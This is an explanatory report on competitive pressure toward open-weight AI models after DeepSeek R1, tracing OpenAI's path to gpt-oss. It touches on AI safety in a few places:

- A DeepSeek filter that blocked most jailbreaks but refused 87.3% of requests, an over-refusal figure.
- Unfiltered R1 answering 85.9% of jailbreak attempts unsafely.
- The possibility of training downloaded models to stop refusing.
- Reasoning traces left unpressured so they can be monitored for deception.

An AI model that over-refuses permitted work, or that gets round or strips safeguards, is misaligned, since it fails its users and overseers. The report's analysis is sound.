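# Competitive pressure toward open-weight AI models after DeepSeek R1

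## What did DeepSeek release in January 2025, and how open were American developers before it?

Competitive pressure toward open-weight AI models is pressure on a company to let anyone download its models because a rival already does. The subject drew wide attention after 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a model that came close to the best American system of its kind on many tests. Within seven months, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, and the US government had endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan. One hypothesis is that these events are part of a race to open, in which each developer releases stronger open-weight models, or releases them sooner, because its rivals do. Testing this hypothesis requires knowing what DeepSeek released and what American companies were already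 releasing.

### What a download contains

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. When a user types a question, software breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through many multiplications with the weights, and produces an answer one token at a time. Training, the process of finding good values for the weights, accounts for nearly all the expense. Copying the finished weights costs about as much as copying any other large file.

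Anyone with the weights file can run the model on their own machines without paying the developer or appearing in its logs. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose. They can use its answers to train another model, which is called distillation. They can also train it to stop refusing requests, a risk that DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges in its safety statement.

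A developer cannot take back a model's weights once others have downloaded them. It can delete its own copy from the web, but it cannot delete or correct the copies on other people's disks. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can patch it overnight or block an abusive customer.

DeepSeek's chat service has a safety filter that is separate from R1's weights. It checks conversations against a list of keywords, passes suspicious ones to a second model for review, and retracts answers that fail. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, Guo and colleagues attacked R1 with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse. Without the filter, R1 gave an unsafe response 85.9% of the time. With it, the figure fell to 4.3%, though the system then refused 87.3% of the requests. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without the filter and has to build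 one if they want it.

Developers differ in how much of a model they release. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, only through an app or a programming interface (API). Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer may keep the training data and code private. An open-source model includes the weights, along with the code and the information about training data that others would need to study and rebuild it.

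Companies and journalists often use "open-source" for both of the last two. DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as "fully open-source", but by these definitions it is an open-weight model. The company published the weights, the code for running the model and a long technical paper. In the paper, DeepSeek also promises the data from the later stages of training, but it gives only "xxx" in place of the web address, and it offers no access to the trillions of tokens of text used to train the underlying model.

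DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence, and explicitly invited others to distil the model and sell what they made with it.

### How DeepSeek built R1, and how good it was

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers and can check and correct itself along the way. OpenAI introduced the first prominent model of this type, o1, in September 2024, about four months before R1.

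DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general model it had published in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture-of-experts, so it needs much less computation to run than its size suggests. It is still too large for a home computer. DeepSeek's sample instructions are for a system with sixteen of Nvidia's H800 data-centre chips.

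The team first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a computer can check. It gave the model no worked solutions from humans. For each question the model produced sixteen attempts, and each attempt earned a reward, *r*, for a correct answer in the right format. The training algorithm then compared every attempt with the others in its group:

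*advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group*

If four of the sixteen attempts are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Over 10,400 rounds, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of reasoning grew far longer.

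R1-Zero's output was hard to read, however, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument. To address this in R1, the team first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning. They next fine-tuned it on about 800,000 samples, most of them correct solutions from its own earlier stage, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

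Guo and colleagues set the result beside V3 and o1:

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, % solved) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software, % solved) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions, % correct) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
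| Aider Polyglot (code editing, % correct) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions, % correct) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek's announcement put R1 "on par with OpenAI-o1", which is fair for contest mathematics and programming but not for factual recall, where R1 is far behind. The two companies tested their models separately. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because OpenAI's API is hard to reach from mainland China. The team also acknowledges that R1's training data may include paraphrases of older test questions. On the 2025 AIME, which came out after the training, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 80%. That small gap is probably a better guide to how the models compare than their nearly equal scores on the 2024 paper.

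The six smaller models released alongside R1 may have been more useful than R1 itself to people without data-centre chips. DeepSeek made them by distillation, fine-tuning existing open-weight models on the 800,000 samples. Four started from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba, and two from Llama, by the American company Meta. They range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. IBM's explainer *DeepSeek* cautions that they are fundamentally different from R1 despite their names. They are also weaker, but the 32-billion-parameter version still solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems. When the team trained a model of that size with reinforcement learning instead, without R1 as a teacher, it solved 47.0%. For a small developer, access to a strong model's output was therefore more useful than the paper's reinforcement learning method.

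R1 showed users its full chain of reasoning, which made that reasoning easy to collect. The technology newsletter Interconnected points out that OpenAI and other American companies had been reluctant to show theirs for fear that competitors would train on it.

### What the $6 million paid for

The most widely repeated figure was a training cost of about $6 million. It comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and refers to V3, the general model on which R1 was built. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million H800 chip-hours used in the final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million.

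The V3 figure estimates what the one successful run would have cost at a rental rate. DeepSeek said in the same document that it excluded earlier research and trial experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the 2,048 chips in the cluster. A later revision of the R1 paper puts the cost of turning V3 into R1 at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rate. Together the two come to about $5.9 million, still excluding failures and experiments. Interconnected calls DeepSeek's claim misleading on these grounds, but mistakenly attributes V3's chip-hours to R1. The criticism fits the headlines better than it fits DeepSeek, which had disclosed the figure's limits.

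*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks DeepSeek's reported training figures for V3 against the usual rules for how much computation a model needs. A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, or 13.4 trillion tokens for V3, and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion. The formulas then predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, against the reported 2.8 million. The predicted cost is only $2.9 million because the calculation assumes a lower price for computing. The check takes DeepSeek's description of the model as given, so it tests only whether the figures are consistent and cannot show what the company spent in total. It does suggest that DeepSeek trained V3 efficiently within known limits and had not found a way around them.

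### The week that followed

The reaction took a week. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's free chat app had topped Apple's App Store, according to The Frontier's *DeepSeek Day* (2025), an anonymous online account. The app's popularity is weak evidence of demand for open weights, because its users sent their questions to DeepSeek's servers, as ChatGPT's users send theirs to OpenAI.

That same Monday, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train on, fell nearly 17%. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*, put the loss at over $589 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. NBC DFW reported that shares in Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, which sell equipment or computing capacity for data centres, fell at least 8.7%. President Donald Trump, a week into his second term, told House Republicans in Florida that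 DeepSeek's release should be a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Investors were reacting mainly to DeepSeek's low cost. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025), an Investing.com report, attributes the sell-off to doubts about heavy spending on AI infrastructure, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed fewer. But the $5.576 million figure had been public since December and had not caused a sell-off on this scale. In January, DeepSeek added a reasoning model near the level of o1, a free app that millions of people could try, and weights that specialists could download and test. One day's share prices can't show how much each of these contributed, so the crash is poor evidence that openness itself frightened investors.

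### American practice before R1

American developers fell along a wide range in January 2025.

OpenAI was mostly closed, though it had once been more open. In 2019 it initially held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, releasing the model in stages over the year. It then stopped publishing the weights of its main language models, and in 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API. It still released some other kinds of models openly, including the speech-recognition system Whisper in 2022, which supports Interconnected's point that OpenAI regularly published models before ChatGPT. Anthropic had not released the weights of any of its Claude models.

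Meta was the most open of the large companies. It had been publishing its Llama models since 2023, at first for researchers and then for most businesses, and in July 2024 it released a version with 405 billion parameters, its largest model at the time. Llama's licence was more restrictive than R1's, requiring companies whose products have more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta. Google kept its strongest models, Gemini, closed but published a smaller family, Gemma, from February 2024.

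Two American non-profits, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, were more open than any of these companies. They published training data and code along with weights, but their models were much less capable than the best models at the time.

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered a study of models with widely available weights, which the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) carried out. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*, dated 30 July 2024, lists seven developers, five of them American, that had released weights, "though not always their most advanced models".

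NTIA considered restricting model weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, or simply promoting openness, and chose the second. It based its decision on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing technology, including closed models. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It therefore recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to limit access if the risks grew.

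NTIA wanted measurements of, among other things, the open-closed gap, which is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It also admitted that its plan had a weakness, because evidence that a kind of model is dangerous might appear only after someone has built or released one, and by then its weights may be impossible to recall.

Later accounts tend to oversimplify this history. Owen Daniels and Hanna Dohmen of the think tank CSET (March 2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, describe the American call for open models after R1 as a shift from closed or proprietary ones. That is right for OpenAI. It is half right for Washington, since NTIA had already presented its 2024 advice as support for making powerful models widely available, and the government later promoted them more actively. It is mostly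 wrong for Meta and Google. Llama and Gemma were established series, and new versions were to be expected whatever DeepSeek did, so another release in either is weak evidence of Chinese influence. A change in the timing, strength or licence of those releases would be stronger evidence, as would open weights from a company that had stopped publishing them.

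## Why would a rival's free model push a company to publish its own?

A company that sells access to a closed model can lose sales by publishing the weights, because customers can then run the model themselves or buy it from a cheaper host. If a rival's free model has already taken those customers, the company has less to lose by publishing. The rival's model may also draw away developers, staff or political support. Different companies face different pressures, and they can respond to some of them without publishing anything.

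### Lost customers and falling prices

Once a model's weights are released under a permissive licence, anyone with suitable chips can sell access to it. Hosts then compete, and the price falls towards the cost of running the model. A company selling a closed model of similar ability has to cut its price or lose customers. Lindy, an American startup, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says the switch saves millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

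The best public evidence of such switching comes from gateways, services that connect a customer's software to many companies' models and count the tokens that pass through. On the gateway run by Vercel, a web-hosting company, open-weight models processed 11% of tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports a share of 56% in August, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reports more than 70% in October.

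In August, open-weight models accounted for 56% of the tokens on the gateway but only 14% of estimated spending, and closed models accounted for the rest. From these shares, Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, calculated that a closed-weight token cost about 7.8 times as much as an open-weight one.

The pressure hit companies unevenly. In July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Google's share of tokens fell from 24.0% to 10.7%, and most of what it lost went to DeepSeek. Total volume grew by 59%, so Google's own volume fell by about 29%. Anthropic's share slipped by two points to 29.8%, but its volume grew by almost half, and it collected 65% of all spending. Google sold cheap models for simple tasks, where DeepSeek was a ready substitute, while Anthropic had no low-end business to lose.

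Anthropic's protection weakened later in the year. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* reports that Anthropic's share of spending had halved since December to about 32%. OpenAI's share rose from about 9% to 15% over the same period, so some of the money may have moved from one closed developer to another. Buyers also economised, according to data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform. Fortune (2026) reports that the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents, and that frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September.

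A company under price pressure can sell a cheaper closed model instead of publishing weights. OpenAI's average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 42% in July, mainly because 85% of its added volume went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. Price pressure favours publishing only when a company can't match the rival's price profitably or has little left to earn from the model.

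### What the gateway figures miss

OpenRouter, the other large gateway, shows a similar shift, though its figures usually group models by country. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* reports that OpenRouter's monthly traffic grew from about 21 trillion tokens in September 2025 to over 380 trillion in August 2026. Chinese models took a lasting lead around 19 March 2026 and reached nearly two-thirds of usage in July. Models offered free of charge account for only about 10% of the traffic, so they don't explain the rise.

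The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz found that six models accounted for 80% of OpenRouter's volume in the week of 10 August. They cost about $0.50 per million tokens on average, against $20 for Claude Fable 5, and scored about 77% as high as the best model on a composite index of ability. Customers were choosing models that were good enough for the task.

These shares don't cover the whole market. OpenRouter's rankings leave out ChatGPT subscribers and, as Tunguz notes, companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They also leave out companies that download a model and run it on their own machines, so they miss some open-weight use. Gateway customers are also unusually ready to switch models, since easy switching is the reason to use a gateway.

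A model's share of tokens can also differ widely from its share of customers. In June, open-weight models had 29% of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). A few heavy users can change the total a lot. New work can also raise a model's share without reducing the use of competing models. Vercel describes the demand for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, as new rather than diverted.

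Vercel's open-weight share covers only four labs that serve their own models at scale: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. All four are Chinese, so the figure leaves out American open-weight models. Vercel also values each request at list price, which ignores discounts.

OpenRouter's weekly figures have a different problem, in that reports of the Chinese share vary. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives Chinese models 61.2 trillion of 127 trillion tokens, or 48%, for 7–13 September. Exame's *Como a IA barata da China tomou conta das empresas* (2026), citing the broadcaster CNBC, gives 57% to 67% for the following week. The weekly count probably covers only the leading models, which may explain the difference. In the October figures in Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, the Chinese total of 86.7 trillion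 tokens is only about 5 trillion more than the combined total for the top five models.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a firm earns 100 from closed models. If it published its older model, it would lose 35 in sales because some customers would stop paying for access, but gain 12 from support contracts, new developers and goodwill. The net loss would be 23, so it keeps the model closed.

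A rival then releases a free model about as good as the firm's older one and takes 30 of those 35 in sales, so the firm's income falls to 70. Publishing the older model would now cost the firm only the remaining 5 in sales and still bring in 12. The firm could also publish its best model, but customers still pay well for that one.

| Choice | Sales lost by publishing | Gains from publishing | Net result |
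|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, before the rival's release | 35 | 12 | −23 |
| Older model, after the rival's release | 5 | 12 | +7 |
| Best model, after the rival's release | 50 | 20 | −30 |

The firm publishes the older model and ends up with 77, which is better than 70 and worse than the 100 it started with. Publishing recovers a small part of what the rival took. If *S* is the sales that publishing would have cost before the rival arrived, *R* the part of those sales the rival takes anyway, and *G* the gains, the firm should publish when:

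*G > S − R*

The rival has to take more than 23 of the 35 for the older model, and more than 30 of the 50 for the best one. A free model that trails the frontier usually won't take that much from the best model, so the example predicts that firms will publish models weaker than their own best. The prediction would change if free models caught up with the frontier. According to Exame, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's model-testing body, judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. A model that far behind competes mainly with what American companies sold eight months earlier.

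The example leaves out some things that would make publishing less attractive. The rival's release may reduce the gains from publishing as well as the costs, because developers who have settled on the rival's model have less reason to try another. If the gains fell from 12 to 4, the firm would keep its older model closed. It might also do better by cutting its price, since a cheaper closed version that won back 10 of the lost 30 would be worth more than the 7 from publishing. And because a firm can't recall its weights once they are published, it may prefer to wait if it thinks the customers could return.

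### Developers who build on the rival's model

Developers fine-tune the models they adopt, write software for them and publish their own versions. This work makes a model more useful to other developers, and the model's owner benefits from improvements it didn't pay for. If a rival's model becomes the usual starting point, the company it displaces loses this help, often before it loses any revenue.

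The most detailed counts come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, April 2026), which tracks about 1,500 text-generating models released since ChatGPT and leaves out image generators and other specialised systems. Most of the data comes from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. Hugging Face supplied monthly download figures for the leading developers up to July 2025, and from then on Lambert and Brand recorded the totals for all public models every day. They removed unusual spikes from the earlier series and assigned each model to the country where its developer is headquartered.

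| Region | Downloads to March 2025 | Downloads to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. Lambert and Brand also used the tags that name each model's parent to count derivatives, the new models that developers make from existing ones. The share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Derivative counts are better evidence of who builds on whom, because making a derivative takes some work.

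Downloads are a rougher measure. Every request for a model file counts, including requests from automated tests, and a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are cheap to run and test, account for about three-quarters of downloads. The three regional figures add up to 2.04 billion, although Lambert and Brand elsewhere put the total at over 3 billion. They also have a stake in the result, since the data grew out of the ATOM Project, which calls for more investment in American open models. Still, their other sources support the same conclusion.

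DeepSeek accounts for only a small part of the Chinese lead in downloads. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026. Without Qwen, China's total would be about 208 million, well below America's. Lambert and Brand trace Qwen's rise to a version released in September 2024, four months before R1.

DeepSeek's effect is clearer in their OpenRouter data, which cover only the ten most-used open models each month. Meta's share of those models' tokens peaked at 37.4% in January 2025, when R1 was released, and had fallen to zero by August because no Llama model made the top ten. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had up to 75.6% in June. DeepSeek may not have caused all of Meta's loss, because Lambert and Brand date Meta's collapse on these platforms to after it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

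This kind of pressure is therefore strongest for companies that already publish weights. Meta had a large community of developers around its weights that it could lose. A company that sold only closed models had no such community, though developers who used its API could still leave.

A company that publishes an open model after its rivals can still win developers over, at least if it is as famous as OpenAI. Lambert and Brand score a model by dividing its downloads a given number of days after release by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age, so a score of 1 means the two are equal. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 19 after a week and 20 after 180 days. DeepSeek V3.2, whose developer is much better known for open models, stayed below 1 in its size class.

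### Selling what goes with a free model

Some companies earn more from what people need to run a model than from the model itself. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when more people run models. Cloud companies rent out computers and can charge for hosting. For these companies, a free model is a kind of advertisement, and they may lose almost no sales by releasing it.

Nvidia's open models were downloaded 30.7 million times between August 2025 and March 2026, the most for any of the newer American open developers that Lambert and Brand track. In July 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter asking lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". About two dozen companies and groups signed it, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The signers included Microsoft, IBM and Meta, which all make most of their money from things other than selling access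 to their own models.

Companies that sell chips or cloud computing have a reason to publish models whether or not a rival does, and a rival's free model may even weaken that reason. Nvidia gains whenever someone buys its chips to run R1, and a cloud company can host R1 under its MIT licence without training anything. The pressure to publish returns if the rival's model leads users to someone else's chips or cloud.

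Selling services around cheap models also takes a lot of volume. OpenRouter keeps about 5% of what customers spend, so it earns about $1 per million tokens on Claude Fable 5, which is priced at $20, and 2.5 cents on the popular models, which average $0.50. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, by the research firm Sacra, estimates that OpenRouter's earnings per token fell about 60% as customers moved to cheaper models. Its revenue still grew because traffic grew faster.

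OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell the model itself, through subscriptions and APIs. They have fewer other products for a free model to promote, so they have less reason to publish one for that purpose.

### Recruitment and reputation

Researchers often want outsiders to read, test and use their work. A company with a widely used open model can offer them this, and candidates can examine the model before applying. If universities start studying a rival's model, a closed company may find it harder to hire these researchers. It may also look less innovative, even if its unpublished models are better.

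Reputational pressure to publish should be strongest on companies known for openness. Meta had presented itself as a leader in open models, and OpenAI had chosen a name that suggested openness and had been more open in its early years. The pressure should be weaker on a company known for caution, which might lose the trust of its own staff by publishing a powerful model. A small model or a good research paper may satisfy much of the demand for openness, so reputation gives a company little reason to publish the weights of its best model.

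Downloads and token shares can't measure whether openness helps a company hire and keep staff. Evidence would have to come from hiring records or from staff explaining why they joined or left, and it would be hard to separate the effect of openness from the effects of pay, computing resources and interest in the work.

### National influence

Governments have their own reason to care which models the world builds on, because if foreign companies and universities rely on Chinese models, China may gain influence over technical standards and the businesses that grow up around them. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that America's bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Global Times, a Chinese outlet, describes the American interest in open models as "a shift forced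 by market realities". It has an obvious interest in presenting it that way, and an American advocate of more public spending might also have a reason to do so.

A company takes on the downsides of publishing its weights, while the country as a whole gets most of any gain in influence. Competition for national influence therefore puts pressure on governments first, and on companies when a government offers money or contracts, threatens regulation, or makes publishing a way to win political favour. This pressure might not lead to more openness, since a government can also respond by discouraging the use of Chinese models.

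### What a race to open would look like

The firm in the invented example is under competitive pressure, but the pressure is weaker than in a race, where each release pushes other developers to open their models further. The firm responds once and stops at the point where publishing more would cost more than it brings in.

How far a company's open-weight models trail its own best closed ones is a more useful measure of a race than improvement in the open models alone, because nearly all models improve with time. If a company's open models are always about as good as its closed models of twelve months earlier, they will get stronger every year without any change in policy. But if the delay falls from twelve months to eight and then to four, and each drop follows a rival's release, a race is a much better explanation.

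Earlier release dates and looser licences would also be signs of a race if they followed a rival's release. But a race requires each side to respond to the other. If American companies react to Chinese releases but Chinese companies would have published the same weights anyway, the American companies are following the Chinese ones rather than racing them.

### How to tell whether R1 caused a release

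Many of the models released after R1 came out on 20 January 2025 would have been released without it. Developers need months to train, test and prepare a model, so one that came out a few weeks after R1 was probably already in progress. R1 could still have changed that model's licence or release date.

Timing also makes it hard to attribute a company's decision to R1, which was one of several strong Chinese models. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 passed the best American open model on Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Qwen3 followed in April 2025, and a wave of other Chinese models came out that summer. A company that decided to publish in mid-2025 could have been reacting to any of them.

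The large loss of customers came later still. Chinese models averaged 11% of OpenRouter's traffic in 2025 and exceeded 30% every week from 8 February 2026, according to The Decoder. A company that published weights in 2025 may have expected losses on this scale but, judging by gateway traffic, had not yet suffered them.

A company's stated reasons for releasing a model are better evidence of its motive if it gave them early and had little to gain from them. An executive who says a release will help America compete with China may be describing the motive or seeking favour in Washington. Internal messages from the weeks after R1 would be stronger evidence, as would a public change of mind before the company had a product to promote. Silence proves little, because few companies like to admit that a competitor pressured them into a decision.

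If a company planned a release before R1, R1 is less likely to have caused it, though it may still have influenced the details. Training dates, earlier promises and the company's release history can help show what was planned. If a company had planned a small model for researchers and then published a much larger one under a permissive licence, R1 might explain the difference. Judging R1's influence on gpt-oss therefore depends largely on what OpenAI had planned for the model before January 2025.

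The last test is to compare similar companies that were exposed to R1 to different degrees, since it reached every company on the same day and left no unaffected group. If lost customers drove the response, companies that sold cheap models, such as Google and OpenAI, should have become more open than Anthropic. If competition for developers drove it, Meta should have responded most strongly. If all of them became more open to the same degree, a shared cause such as government policy or cheaper training would be more likely.

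## Did DeepSeek cause OpenAI to release gpt-oss?

R1 probably led OpenAI to commit to an old idea, releasing an open-weight model, and to publish a stronger one than it would otherwise have chosen. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board that he wanted to release a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. The email became public through the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reprinted the passage on his blog.

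Altman wanted to act soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI was the company behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights had come out that August. He argued that a release would discourage others from publishing models of similar strength and make it harder for new competitors to raise money. His motive was competitive, but he expected a release by OpenAI to reduce releases by others rather than start a race to open models.

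OpenAI did not carry out the plan. In 2023 and 2024 it built a large business selling access to closed language models and published no major model, while Meta released three generations of Llama. The email is good evidence that OpenAI's idea of publishing a model didn't come from DeepSeek, but the two years of inaction suggest that competition from Meta wasn't enough to make OpenAI go ahead.

### From a Reddit answer to a release

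On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1 came out, Altman took questions from the public on Reddit. When asked about releasing weights and publishing research, he replied that OpenAI was discussing it. According to Fortune (2025), he said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed "a different open source strategy". He added that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view" and that it was "not our current highest priority".

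In the same session, Altman said he expected OpenAI to build better models but to hold "less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2025) reproduces. Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, also said the company was considering opening older models that were no longer state of the art.

By 31 March, OpenAI's plan had grown from the retired models Weil had talked about to a new model of the same type as R1. Techyes' *OpenAI teases a new open source AI model* quotes a post in which Altman announced "a powerful new open-weight language model with reasoning", due in the coming months.

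The release then slipped twice. In June, Altman said the model would come later in the summer because the researchers had made an unexpected advance worth the wait. In July, he postponed it again, without a new date, so that OpenAI could run more safety tests, as heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, six months after Altman's Reddit answer. On 7 August it released GPT-5, its new flagship, as a closed model.

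### What OpenAI published

Like R1, both models are text-only reasoning models with a mixture-of-experts design, but they are far smaller. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger one has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. The smaller one has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion.

OpenAI also compressed the weights, storing most of them in about four bits each. The larger model takes up roughly 60 GB, so it fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. At the more usual sixteen bits, it would need about 234 GB, or several chips. The smaller model runs in 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. DeepSeek's sample instructions for R1, by comparison, assumed sixteen data-centre chips.

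OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as R1's MIT licence and lets anyone modify the models and sell the result. A separate usage policy applies, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

Users can read gpt-oss's full chain of reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden in o1 and its other closed reasoning models. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on that reasoning so that researchers could monitor it for signs of deception or misuse. Publishing it also let competitors train on it, a concession OpenAI had not made with the models it sold.

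On its page for open models, OpenAI sets the two beside o3, its strongest reasoning model that spring, and the smaller o4-mini:

| Test (% correct) | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.3 | 90.0 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 83.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 17.3 | 19.0 | 17.7 | 24.9 |
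| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96.0 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 95.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 98.7 | 97.9 | 99.5 | 98.4 |

OpenAI claimed in its release post that gpt-oss-120b beat o4-mini on both AIME papers and at least matched it on MMLU, but in the table o4-mini is ahead on all three. "Near-parity", which the post also uses, is a fairer description. OpenAI also reported that gpt-oss-120b beat o3-mini, an earlier small reasoning model, and that gpt-oss-20b matched or exceeded it.

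OpenAI had launched o3-mini on 31 January, the day of Altman's Reddit answer, and o4-mini in mid-April. With gpt-oss, it was therefore giving away models roughly equivalent to those it had started selling four to six months earlier.

OpenAI published no comparison with Chinese models. Sharon Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company preferred to let outsiders test the models and "make up their own minds". Existing scores allow a rough comparison with R1. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 71.5% in DeepSeek's own tests, the same as gpt-oss-20b, which has about a thirtieth as many parameters. That score is for the January version of R1, but DeepSeek had updated the model in May.

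### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI did not publish the training data for gpt-oss. It described the text only as mostly English, with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge. By this report's definitions, gpt-oss, like R1, is open-weight but not open-source.

OpenAI also kept its best models and the methods behind them private. Goldman quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that OpenAI built gpt-oss only from architectural parts that were already public. That allowed it to release a useful model without revealing how its closed ones worked. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that Meta and the French company Mistral had been similarly careful with their open models.

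Goldman goes too far in listing the routing mechanism, which picks the experts that handle each token, among the things OpenAI left undescribed. OpenAI published working code for running gpt-oss that includes the routing. She also gives the wrong number of experts, 12 active out of 64. OpenAI's table lists 4 out of 128 for the larger model and 4 out of 32 for the smaller.

OpenAI behaved much like the hypothetical firm that published its older model and kept its best one. Reed Albergotti (2025) observed in *OpenAI launches new open models, rivaling offerings by DeepSeek and Meta* that the open models could compete with some of the closed products OpenAI was selling. But GPT-5 was about to replace o3 and o4-mini in ChatGPT, so OpenAI would soon have earned less from models of that quality whatever DeepSeek did. The sales at risk (*S* in the earlier inequality) were therefore falling, and publishing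 would have been fairly cheap in August 2025 even without a Chinese rival. The low cost helps to explain the date of the release, but not why OpenAI committed itself in March.

### The evidence that R1 mattered

The timing of the commitment is the best evidence for R1's influence. Llama had been available for two years, and some customers had always wanted to run models on their own machines, yet OpenAI released no open-weight language model in that time. Within two weeks of R1's release, Altman conceded that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, and within ten weeks the company had promised a new open-weight reasoning model.

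The model was probably finished after R1 too. OpenAI put gpt-oss through a process similar to the one it used for o4-mini, which came out in April 2025. The training text ends in June 2024, but developers often use text that is many months old, so the cutoff doesn't show when OpenAI trained the model.

Altman told reporters later in August that without the release, the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models". He called this "a factor in our decision, for sure", and added, "Wasn't the only one, but that loomed large." CNBC reported the remarks, and Newsio (2025) includes the full passage.

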